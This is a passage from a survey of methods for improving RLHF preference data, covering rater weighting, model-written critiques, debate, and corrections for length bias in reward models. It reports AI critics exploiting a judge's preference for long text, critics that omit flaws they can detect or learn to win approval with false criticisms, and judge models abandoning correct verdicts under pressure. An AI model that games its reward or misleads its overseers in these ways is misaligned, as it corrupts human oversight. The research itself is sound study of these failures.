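The ratio can also penalise careful raters. Suppose five privacy prompts range from harmless to dangerous, and a careful rater scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If that rater's other scores are equally spread out, the ratio is about 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. A rater who scores all five prompts 90 but varies their scores on other themes gets a ratio of 0 and looks perfectly consistent. Some "consistent" raters may therefore have reacted to the topic without weighing each request.

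Filtering by this ratio gives stricter raters more influence. That corrects a bias only if the stricter ratings are more accurate, and PluriHarms has no independent standard of harm to test this. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so the filter doesn't simply exclude one social group. But Li and colleagues found that harm ratings varied with education, gender, politics and experience of online abuse, although these and other traits explained only 2.3% of the variation. Li and colleagues treat such disagreement as evidence of different values. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

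### Estimating each rater's error rate

Developers can instead keep every rater and give more weight to the accurate ones. Dawid and Skene proposed the classic method in *Maximum likelihood estimation of observer error-rates using the EM algorithm* (1979). The method starts with a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority vote, and estimates how often each rater disagrees with these answers. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to raters with low error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

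Suppose the method estimates that one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. If the first chooses A and the others choose B, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) ÷ (0.6/0.4)², or 4 to 1, so the method favours A even though two of the three raters chose B.

The basic method assumes that raters make their errors independently, so it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. On a dataset of comparisons like the flattery example, it would estimate that the flattering answers are correct and that each rater is right 80% of the time. The opposite conclusion, that the flattering answers are wrong and each rater is right 20% of the time, fits the choices equally well. The method reaches the wrong conclusion because it starts from the majority vote. If a new rater always chose the correct answer, the method would give that rater an error rate near 100% and count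 their choices as evidence for the flattering answers.

### Adjusting for how raters use the scale

Some raters score everything generously, and some spread their scores more widely than others. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for these habits by fitting a separate line for each rater *j*, without retraining the reward model:

rating = aⱼ × reward model's score + bⱼ + random error

The slope aⱼ describes how much the rater's scores spread out, and the offset bⱼ how generous they are. A line fitted to only a few ratings is unreliable, so Raj moves each rater's estimates towards the average across raters:

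adjusted estimate = ω × rater's own estimate + (1 − ω) × average

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is how much raters truly vary, and V is the uncertainty in this rater's own estimate. If the two are equal, ω is 0.5, and a rater who seems 20 points more generous than average counts as 10 points more generous. As ratings accumulate, V shrinks and the adjusted estimate moves closer to the rater's own.

Raj tested this on 1,394 PRISM raters by predicting scores not yet used to fit the method. Compared with fitting a single line for everyone, the typical prediction error fell from 25.52 to 23.33 points, a reduction of 8.58%. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, so most of the gain came from correcting for how generous each rater was. The method helped only after about five ratings per rater, and it made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters.

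The correction left the reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers unchanged at 68.34%. When one rater judges two answers, the offset applies to both and cancels out, and a positive slope can't reverse their order. A reward model that prefers flattering answers will therefore still prefer them after the correction. Raj also used the corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs and train new models. This raised pair accuracy, which measures only agreement with raters, by 8.8 points for one model and 12.9 for another.

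### Down-weighting suspect comparisons

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, bring in a judgement from outside the preference data. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice. The researchers turn this into a weight w for each comparison (they call it β, which here stands for the KL penalty weight):

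w = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

The Bradley-Terry formula then uses w × (r(A) − r(B)) in place of the plain difference in scores, so a comparison with a weight near zero has almost no effect on the reward model's training. The weight is one half when D equals the threshold t, and k sets how sharply the weight falls as D increases. In the main test k was 30 and t was 0.40, so a comparison with D = 0.3 got a weight of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 got 0.05.

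That test used questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases, such as anchoring (relying too heavily on the first information one receives). Each question had one sound answer and one biased answer. Simulated raters were set to choose the biased answer in three of every four comparisons. If the judge gave each of the three biased choices a weight of 0.05 and the sound one a weight of 0.95, the biased choices would total 0.15 and the sound answer would win.

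A policy trained with these weights chose the sound answer 67.6% of the time. The same model chose it 42.4% of the time before training, and about 1.8% of the time after training on the same data with a fixed weight for every comparison. In a smaller test, the weights gave almost no benefit when the judge considered only whether the question invited a bias, and not what the rater had chosen, because they also discounted raters who had avoided the bias.

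The method works by adding information that the raters' choices don't contain. Horter and colleagues used 20 examples with known answers for each bias to find where the judge tended to get answers backwards, and reversed its verdicts there. The judge still could not recognise every bias. The weights raised the policy's accuracy by more than 80 percentage points over training with a fixed weight for the 21 biases the judge identified with over 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four it identified with less than 55% accuracy.

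The test did not cover flattery, and Wu's experiments with language-model judges give reason for caution there. When Wu correctly reminded models of their own verdict but pressed them to change it, the median model changed its verdict 91.4% of the time.

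## Do model-written critiques help raters catch errors?

In Horter and colleagues' test, a language model looked for bias only after a rater had made a choice. Developers can also use a language model earlier, as a critic that points out possible errors in an answer while the rater is still deciding. A good critique gives raters information they lacked, so it could correct errors they all share, but a bad one could mislead them all in the same direction.

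### Training and using a critic

A critic takes a question and an answer and comments on what is wrong with the answer. The simplest way to train one is to teach a language model to imitate critiques written by people. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) did this at OpenAI for summaries of stories and articles, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, trained a critic of code called CriticGPT, using RLHF on raters' rankings of several critiques of the same program.

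Both projects assume that checking a claimed flaw is easier than finding it. For example, CriticGPT reviewed a program that was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The program tested whether the file's path began with that name, and CriticGPT commented that a folder with a similar name would pass the test. A rater could easily have missed this flaw, but can confirm it in seconds, because "/safedir2" also begins with "/safedir".

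Raters can't rank critiques reliably if they don't know what is wrong with the program. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid raters to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The raters tried their bugs on an existing critic and were told to use only those it missed at least once in three attempts. They then ranked three model-written critiques alongside their own description of the bug. Raters agreed with one another more often about which critique was better when they had a known bug to look for. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

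### Finding more flaws

Saunders and colleagues asked raters to write down every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The raters with critiques found about 50% more flaws. When the summaries were written by a model, raters working alone found flaws in 54% of them and gave an average score of 5.6 out of 7. Raters with critiques found flaws in 78% and gave an average score of 4.9. Most of the additional flaws were minor, though some were more serious.

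Raters who adopt whatever the critic suggests would also report more flaws, whether or not the flaws were real. To check for this, the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a hidden flaw, and later asked the same writers which critiques were valid. Raters found the hidden flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The share of valid critiques hardly changed (73% without help and 71% with it), while the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. These figures imply that invalid critiques also became more common, rising from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

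The same trade-off appeared in code. McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with experienced raters who spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. Other raters, who didn't know the source of each critique, preferred CriticGPT's to the human one 62.8% of the time on bugs ChatGPT had produced by itself and more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. But CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did.

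Some reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted, edited or added to them. These human-model teams missed fewer serious problems than people working alone, but no fewer than CriticGPT alone. They also invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT, so the reviewers' main contribution was to remove false claims. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided people 60.4% of the time, and they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unaided people about as often.

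Developers can make a critic more cautious or more thorough. McAleese and colleagues generated many critiques of each program and selected among them using the reward model's score plus a bonus for each flagged passage. A larger bonus produced critiques that caught more real bugs but also made more false claims. The researchers did not know which balance between the two would give the best preference data.

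The critic also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called "flawless", most of which contained no code. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater read the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison probably overstates how much the critic helps, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had already reported a problem.

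### Choosing the better answer

Preference data records which of two answers a rater chooses, and finding more flaws doesn't necessarily help raters make that choice. A critic may find flaws in both answers, and raters still have to decide which flaws matter more.

Saunders and colleagues first planned to test whether critiques helped raters compare answers, using the combined verdict of five unassisted raters as the standard. Human-written critiques made a single rater significantly more accurate. Model-written critiques produced only small gains that could have been due to chance, and the researchers switched to counting the flaws raters found.

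In a similar experiment, McAleese and colleagues used automatic tests as an independent standard of correctness. Raters saw pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Critiques of both solutions, written by an early version of the critic, did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers suspect that the problems were too hard for the critic, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve them and the critic had only one attempt to find the bug.

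These failures don't show that critiques can never help with comparisons, since critics have improved since 2024. But neither project trained a policy on judgements made with a critic's help, so their evidence is limited to the number of flaws that raters found. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs leads to better policies, and warn that critics may introduce "new consistent biases".

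### Splitting the work between people and AI

Developers could let an AI system do the rating when it is already more accurate than most raters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether human raters could still contribute in that situation. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers was factually accurate. Three specially trained fact-checkers assessed each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct label.

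Raters recruited on Prolific agreed with these labels 75.1% of the time. The majority verdict of several raters on each sentence agreed 80.6% of the time (an appendix gives 84.7%), and an AI fact-checker's verdict agreed 87.7% of the time. The fact-checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted results, and used the share of runs that gave the most common verdict as its confidence.

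The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences, 14.6% of the total. It was right on 60.5% of these, while the raters' majority verdicts were right on 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore used the raters' verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest, which raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points to 89.3%. That may be slightly optimistic, because they chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain.

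The method works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy and people do better than the AI when it is unsure. It would not help with errors the AI makes confidently. It also needs a standard for choosing the cut-off, which the trained fact-checkers supplied here.

When raters could also see the evidence the AI had gathered, their majority verdicts on the 280 sentences were right 84.5% of the time and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Much of this improvement may have come from practice, because the researchers had opened this round to everyone who had taken part before. They acknowledge that this experience could have raised accuracy. A separate experiment with ten non-overlapping groups tests the effect of the evidence more fairly.

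### Evidence, verdicts and over-reliance

One of the ten groups worked without AI help, and the other nine each saw a different display of the AI's work. The groups averaged 72 people. The table shows how often individual raters in three of the groups were right on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

| What raters saw | Where the AI's verdict was right | Where the AI's verdict was wrong | All 280 sentences |
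|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy on these sentences. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts did best where the AI was right, but much worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. Researchers call it over-reliance when people trust an assistant even where they would have judged better alone. Because the AI was wrong on about two-fifths of these sentences, the losses cancelled most of the gains.

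Adding the AI's confidence score to its reasoning and verdicts did not prevent over-reliance. Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw a verdict and a confidence score without reasoning. The effect of a verdict on its own was too small to distinguish from chance. Every display carried a warning that the AI could be wrong.

Quotations helped raters when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, probably because raters still had to reach their own conclusion. Search results without selected quotations left accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.7%, so the benefit seems to have come from selecting the quotations.

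The advantage of quotations is less certain than the table suggests. Of the nine displays, only quotations significantly beat unassisted rating (p = 0.023), and one result at that level is weak evidence across nine comparisons. Quotations also did significantly better than a verdict with a confidence score, but not significantly better than quotations combined with reasoning and verdicts. The evidence that raters over-rely on reasoning and verdicts is much stronger (p < 0.001).

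In another part of the study, Jain and colleagues offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters offered the bonus over-relied on the AI's reasoning and verdicts as much as raters who weren't.

### When raters have more practice

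Jain and colleagues later ran another wave with the same pool of raters. On the full set of 1,918 sentences, unassisted individual raters were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. On the 280 low-confidence sentences they scored 74.1%, and quotations no longer gave a significant improvement. The fullest display, which included reasoning, verdicts and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. Splitting the work still helped, giving an overall accuracy of 90.3% with the majority verdicts of unassisted raters for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest.

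Practice is the most likely reason for the raters' improvement, but the researchers did not randomly assign raters in this wave to practise or not. Some raters had worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks in the meantime, and returning raters may have been better or more motivated from the start. Whatever the cause, raters who knew more had less to gain from the AI's help and could still be misled by it. A developer who tests a display on new raters would have to test it again as they gain experience.

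### Two critics on opposite sides

A rater who sees an argument for only one answer may find it hard to reject. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or another model picks the winner. Each system can improve its chance of winning by exposing the other's false claims.

Jain and colleagues included a simple version among their nine displays. Raters saw two complete fact-checks of the same sentence, one concluding that it was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Raters did not over-rely on the AI, but they also gained nothing where its usual verdict was right. Their accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below the 67.3% of raters with no help and significantly below the 73.3% of those who saw quotations. The researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides, and the display was twice as long as any other, so raters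 may have ignored it.

A larger experiment produced a better result. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for several experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, and about half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. The debate group then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028).

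Another group questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for whichever statement the researchers had assigned to it, true or false. This group's accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The two groups started ten points apart, so comparing their changes in accuracy may overstate the advantage of debate. An accuracy of 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Debate appears to have undone much of the harm from mistaken beliefs without making people reliable judges.

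Carro and colleagues found that combining participants' judgements after a debate improved accuracy more than having participants discuss the debate. When they grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. The discussion did not make participants more accurate. After a debate, 74% of judgements with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were correct, compared with 61% of all judgements.

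When weaker AI models replaced the human judge, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Developers therefore can't assume that a protocol that works with human raters will also work with AI raters.

### Can people tell good critiques from bad ones?

How much a critic helps depends on whether raters reject its mistakes. *EduPanel* (2026) tested this by planting errors in some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asking experts to review the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the correct ratings.

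These rates could be a problem when the AI is usually right. Suppose 10 of its 100 ratings are wrong. Experts like these would object to 4 or 5 of the wrong ratings and 9 of the 90 correct ones. About two-thirds of their objections would be mistaken, and they would miss more than half of the AI's errors.

People who use AI critiques in their work report a similar mixture. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a survey taken after a trial of AI reviews at a large AI conference. Respondents praised the reviews for finding technical mistakes that human reviewers had overlooked, but complained of factual errors and misreadings. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) cites a study of papers in the *Nature* family of journals in which AI reviewers noticed problems that people had missed but were too critical of minor points. It concludes that the harder task is now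 deciding which criticisms are justified.

Some errors are easier to handle because they follow a pattern that users recognise. University teaching assistants interviewed for *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) noticed that an AI assistant tended to mark students more strictly than they did. They said this caused few problems because they could edit its suggestions and the software adopted none automatically. Raters who did not notice the pattern could systematically repeat the AI's error in their own judgements.

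A critic can also bias judgements without making any false claims. A feasibility study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests that a detailed AI critique influences which issues human supervisors pay attention to. In preference data, a critic that reported every factual slip but never mentioned padding would draw raters' attention to the slips and leave their bias towards length uncorrected.

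### Can a critic inherit its raters' bias?

The main objection to critic models is that they can learn rater biases during training. CriticGPT learned from raters' opinions of critiques, so it could have learned to write critiques that appeal to raters for the wrong reasons. If those critiques then guide other raters, the original bias returns and appears to have an independent reviewer's support.

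Defenders of model-written critiques can reply that raters can check a critic's specific claims instead of trusting them, and that checking a claim is easier than finding the flaw. This reply works when raters accept true criticisms more often than false ones. For example, if they accept 90% of the real bugs a critic points out and 20% of the invented ones, training on their approval favours critiques that identify real bugs, even if no rater could have found those bugs alone.

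When raters share a false belief, a critic can win more approval with false criticisms than with true ones. Suppose raters wrongly believe that a treatment works. They might accept 30% of true criticisms of answers that recommend it, and 70% of false criticisms of answers that warn against it. A critic trained on their approval would learn to make the false criticisms. These might be specific and quick to read, but raters would still check them against the same false belief.

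The fact-checking results suggest that supporting evidence matters more than a specific claim. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts also had the quotations and links needed to check them, but where the AI was wrong, they still did worse than raters with no help. Access to evidence doesn't protect raters who accept a claim without checking it, and this problem may grow because RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing.

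Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed a critic learning to exploit a judge's bias. One model solved mathematics problems, the critic argued that the solutions were wrong, and a weaker AI model acted as the judge in place of a human rater. The critic earned more reward the more often the judge sided with it. In early runs, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text.

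The researchers then limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words and penalised the critic for exceeding the limit. The judge now stayed accurate for much longer during training than a judge without a critic. The solver's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that the judge will probably be exploited unless developers restrict the critic. However, their limit also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated errors. It worked because the researchers knew about the length bias and could measure accuracy against correct answers.

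Human approval is an imperfect measure of a critique's quality. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) found that the critiques people preferred did not always lead to better revised answers. A developer could instead reward a critic model for how much its critiques improve answers, but judgments of that improvement are also open to rater bias.

When a bug has been inserted into a program, the person ranking the critiques knows at least one real error in it and so has a partly independent standard for judging them. That should limit how much a critic gains from confident but empty criticism, but it works only for errors that somebody knows how to insert. McAleese and colleagues found that, before they added the search for more thorough critiques, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Raters could also insert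 false statements or padding into ordinary answers, but they can't deliberately insert a false claim that they all believe.

Critics may also fail to mention flaws that they could detect. Saunders and colleagues trained the same model to score summaries and to criticise them. Choosing between two summaries by the model's scores gave better results than choosing by how serious people found its critiques. The gap did not shrink in larger models. The model's scores therefore seemed to reflect some flaws that its critiques did not mention, and raters can check only the flaws that a critic points out.

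## How is a preference for longer answers removed, and how well does it work?

Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words, which stopped their critic from exploiting the judge's preference for long text. One limit can't suit all ordinary answers, because giving a date takes a few words and drafting a contract takes pages. Researchers have therefore tried to remove the preference for length from the reward itself. Because length is easy to measure, they have tested several corrections in detail.

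### How much of the improvement was length?

Language models usually write longer answers after RLHF. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from the added length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains raters' choices between answers to general questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical questions, and RLCD contains conversations in which a language model was told to write both a better and a worse answer.

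The researchers sorted answers from before and after training into bands by length, each 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word). Length can't explain much of a rise in reward within a band, so dividing the average rise within bands by the total rise estimates the share of the gain that came from something other than length.

They also trained policies without a reward model, using the reward 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when an answer has the target length L. Language models then judged each trained policy's answers against those of the same model before training.

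| Preference data | Average tokens before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with the length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because answers before and after training hardly overlapped in length. When the researchers tripled the KL penalty weight, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15.1%. Even so, a reward based only on length did about as well as a learned one on all three datasets.

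The judges may also have favoured long answers, but that doesn't fully explain why the policy trained on length alone won 56% of comparisons. Its answers averaged 118 tokens. When the researchers drew eight answers from the untrained WebGPT model and kept the longest, those answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48%. Training for length seems to have also changed the content, perhaps by making answers more descriptive.

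WebGPT's raters had only a mild preference for length, since always picking the longer answer would have matched their choices 55.7% of the time. Yet among answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the model's predictions never became confident for most comparisons. Most of its confident predictions favored the longer answer, including most of the wrong ones.

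One remedy is to balance the preference data by discarding comparisons until longer and shorter answers win equally often at each size of length difference. On the WebGPT dataset, this removed the correlation between the reward model's scores and length, but the model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. Balancing worked well only on Stack, where the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the untrained model, and judges preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57% of the time.

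### Subtracting a fixed amount per token

The simplest correction to the reward is a linear penalty:

corrected score = score − α × length

If α is 0.005 per token, every 100 tokens lower an answer's score by half a point. Singhal and colleagues scaled the length penalty to the spread of the rewards by adding (1 − length/N) × σ to each score, where N is a maximum length and σ is a running average of the standard deviation of rewards. Training failed on WebGPT and Stack because the reward never rose. On RLCD, the average answer shrank from 94 to 72 tokens, but judges preferred the resulting answers to the standard policy's only 44% of the time.

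The right length penalty, α, also depends on the reward model, since one model's scores may range over 2 points and another's over 2,000. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) subtracted 0.001 points per character from the scores of eight reward models used to rank language models. For one of them, the deduction was too small to make a measurable difference. Some reward models already prefer short answers, so a length penalty strengthens their bias.

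### A separate head for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tried to separate length from quality while the reward model is still learning. A reward model is usually a language model with a final layer, or head, that turns its internal representation of an answer into one number. ODIN has two heads, which give each answer a quality score Q and a length score L. During training, the sum of the two has to predict the raters' choices:

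P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Q(A) + L(A) − Q(B) − L(B))))

On its own, this formula would let the heads divide the work in any way. The researchers therefore added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

|correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length

This loss term is lowest when the quality head, Q, has no correlation with length and the length head, L, has a perfect one. Another term pushes the two heads to rely on unrelated features of the answer. A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both terms perfectly but be useless, so the researchers fixed the size of each head's weights. After training, they discarded L and trained the policy on Q alone. L is meant to account for the choices raters made because of length, so that Q can learn from the content.

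The researchers trained ODIN on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public dataset of rated conversations. On separate test comparisons from the same dataset, the correlation between Q and length was −0.03. Overall accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% where raters had preferred the longer answer, and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% where they had preferred the shorter one.

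Raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test comparisons. An ordinary reward model scored the longer answer higher in about 78% of them, and ODIN still did so in about 73%, which suggests that much of the preference for length remained. One possible reason is that the training term measures correlation across answers to many different prompts, while the Bradley-Terry model compares only answers to the same prompt. A reward model can therefore lower all its scores on prompts that attract long answers. The overall correlation can then be zero even if the model still scores the longer of two answers to each prompt higher.

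The policies trained with ODIN nevertheless improved. Chen and colleagues compared policies with similar average lengths, so that a judge's preference for longer answers could not decide the result. GPT-4 scored ODIN's policies higher at every average length from 210 tokens upwards, even though the researchers had used more computing power to tune the rival policies with a linear penalty and a cap on rewards. Eight college students also preferred ODIN's answers at each of three matched lengths, though with only 60 prompts per length. Raising β also kept answers short, but GPT-4 gave those answers lower scores.

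### Correcting a finished reward model

Huang and colleagues correct the scores of an existing reward model, whereas ODIN requires a new one. They assume each score is the sum of a true quality score and a bias that depends only on length, and they estimate the bias from a large collection of answers the reward model has already scored.

For each answer, their method finds others of similar length and gives the closest ones the most weight. It fits a straight line through their scores and reads off the line's value at the answer's own length. That value, written e below, is the score one would expect from the length alone. The method then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. The corrected difference between two answers is

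(r(A) − r(B)) − (e(length of A) − e(length of B))

The method, called locally weighted regression, fits a new line at each length, so the correction can be large where scores climb quickly with length and small where they level off. If a reward model prefers short answers, the correction favours longer ones. The method needs no training and takes about 30 seconds for 300,000 answers on a single processor.

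The researchers tested the method on 33 reward models. Accuracy on RewardBench rose by 2.93 points on average, with changes ranging from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of 9. Adding a linear penalty raised the average gain to 3.11 points. However, a rule that always picks the shorter answer scores 60% on RewardBench, so some of the gain may come from the benchmark's bias towards short answers. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *CoLD* that the method can also harm reward models that score steps in mathematics.

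### A length term in direct preference optimisation

Some developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy without a separate reward model. In an ideally trained policy, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability × exp(score / β). DPO rearranges this formula to calculate the score as β × log(new/old) plus a constant, which cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Training adjusts the policy until these scores fit the raters' choices.

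Huang and colleagues describe several earlier methods that add a length penalty to these implied scores. One way to derive such a penalty is to ask for the policy that would be ideal if each answer's reward were its score minus α × length. The same reversal then gives

score = β × log(new/old) + α × length + constant

The Bradley-Terry formula now includes α times the difference in length between the two answers. When the preferred answer is longer, this term accounts for part of the rater's choice, so the policy learns less from that choice.

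Suppose α is 0.005 per token, the answers differ by 100 tokens, and training has just begun. The formula gives a 62% probability that the rater chose the longer answer and a 38% probability that the rater chose the shorter one. The size of a training step is proportional to one minus the probability of the rater's actual choice, which is 0.38 for the longer answer and 0.62 for the shorter one. The policy's update is therefore about 65% larger when the rater chose the shorter answer.

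Other versions of DPO divide the implied score by the answer's length, or compute it from the same number of tokens in both answers.

### Correcting the scoreboard

Evaluators can also correct for length, separately from any correction to the reward. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 judges a model's answers to 805 instructions against those of a fixed baseline model. Its first version favoured wordy models. A later version uses regression to estimate how much of the judge's preference comes from length, then removes that part to give a length-controlled win rate.

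Huang and colleagues report a test of the original and length-controlled versions in which the same models were told to answer normally, briefly or at length. A measure of how much these instructions changed the win rate was 27.9% for the original version and 11.0% for the length-controlled one. Length control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, from 0.927 to 0.975.

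When evaluators adjust a model's win rate for answer length, developers are more likely to notice if training has taught the model to pad its answers, but the model still pads them. To change this behaviour, developers have to correct the reward.

Huang and colleagues scored five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, corrected the scores, and used the best and worst answer to each prompt as preference data for DPO. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B with one of their two reward models.

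| Training reward | Length-controlled win rate | Average characters | Average on eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.9% | 1,967 | 62.7 |
| Original scores | 41.8% | 2,404 | 60.5 |
| Linear penalty | 50.0% | 1,989 | 61.8 |
| Local regression | 51.4% | 1,867 | 61.9 |

Both corrections kept answers close to their original length, and the linear penalty, which takes little compute, did nearly as well as local regression. The win rates don't independently test the corrections, because the scoreboard also treats the effect of length as bias. The other benchmarks are more informative, since most have known correct answers. Training on the original scores lowered their average by 2.2 points, and local regression avoided about two-thirds of that loss.

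### When length carries content

Suppose answer A has 200 tokens and scores 2.0, while answer B has 400 tokens and scores 2.6. If length adds 0.5 points per 100 tokens, a developer who believes that this whole effect is bias subtracts 1.0 from A and 2.0 from B. That leaves A with 1.0 and B with 0.6, so A now scores higher.

But longer answers sometimes contain more of what the user needs. If half the effect of length reflects real content, the right deduction is 0.25 per 100 tokens. A then scores 1.5 and B scores 1.6, so B wins. A wins if the deduction is above 0.3. The preference data can't show whether the right deduction is above or below 0.3, because they don't record whether a rater chose B for its additional facts or for its length.

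The larger deduction would then be an overcorrection, and a policy trained with it would learn to leave out things that users need.

Experiments can separate the effect of length from the effect of content in special cases. Zheng and colleagues lengthened steps in mathematical solutions by repeating or rewording them, and the reward model's scores rose. That increase is bias, because the reasoning hadn't changed. In most real comparisons, though, the longer answer also says something different, so the effect of padding alone doesn't show how much to deduct from its score.

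Like the first developer, local regression removes the whole effect of length, because it assumes that true quality is, on average, unrelated to length. Huang and colleagues recognise that this assumption can fail, so they let developers multiply the correction by a constant γ. If the regression found a slope of 0.5 per 100 tokens, setting γ to 0.5 would give the smaller deduction, and B would win.

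Developers still need some way to choose γ. The best value on RewardBench was 1.4, which removes more than the whole effect of length, as expected on a benchmark that favours short answers. Tuning γ on RewardBench would carry that preference into training. γ is also the same for every prompt, so the correction doesn't adjust for whether a prompt asks for a one-line definition or a detailed plan.

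### Penalties that adapt to the prompt

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, judge an answer's length against other answers to the same prompt. Their method, group relative reward rescaling (GR3), builds on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO draws a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive result become more likely. Before that step, GR3 adjusts each reward:

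adjusted reward = reward / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

An answer twice as long as the average loses the same share of its reward whether the average is 50 tokens or 1,000, so the penalty isn't heavier for prompts that need long answers.

GR3 divides the reward instead of subtracting a length penalty because subtraction lets the policy raise a worthless answer's reward by shortening it. With division, a reward of zero stays at zero. When the researchers tried subtraction, answers shrank rapidly and the original reward fell at every penalty strength they tested. For chat, they first converted the reward model's scores to values between 0 and 1 to make training more stable. The conversion also avoids negative rewards, which would rise when divided and so favour long answers.

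To limit overcorrection, they look for the largest penalty strength, α, that doesn't discourage a typical good answer. They require that a hypothetical answer with the group's highest reward and average length have an adjusted reward no lower than the group's average in about 99.9% of cases. They used an α of 0.33 for mathematics and 0.00133 for chat.

At the chat setting, an answer twice the average length loses only about 0.13% of its reward. Length therefore matters mainly when the answers in a group have almost equal rewards, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies small differences. This may explain why answers first grew longer during training and then became shorter once the reward had levelled off.

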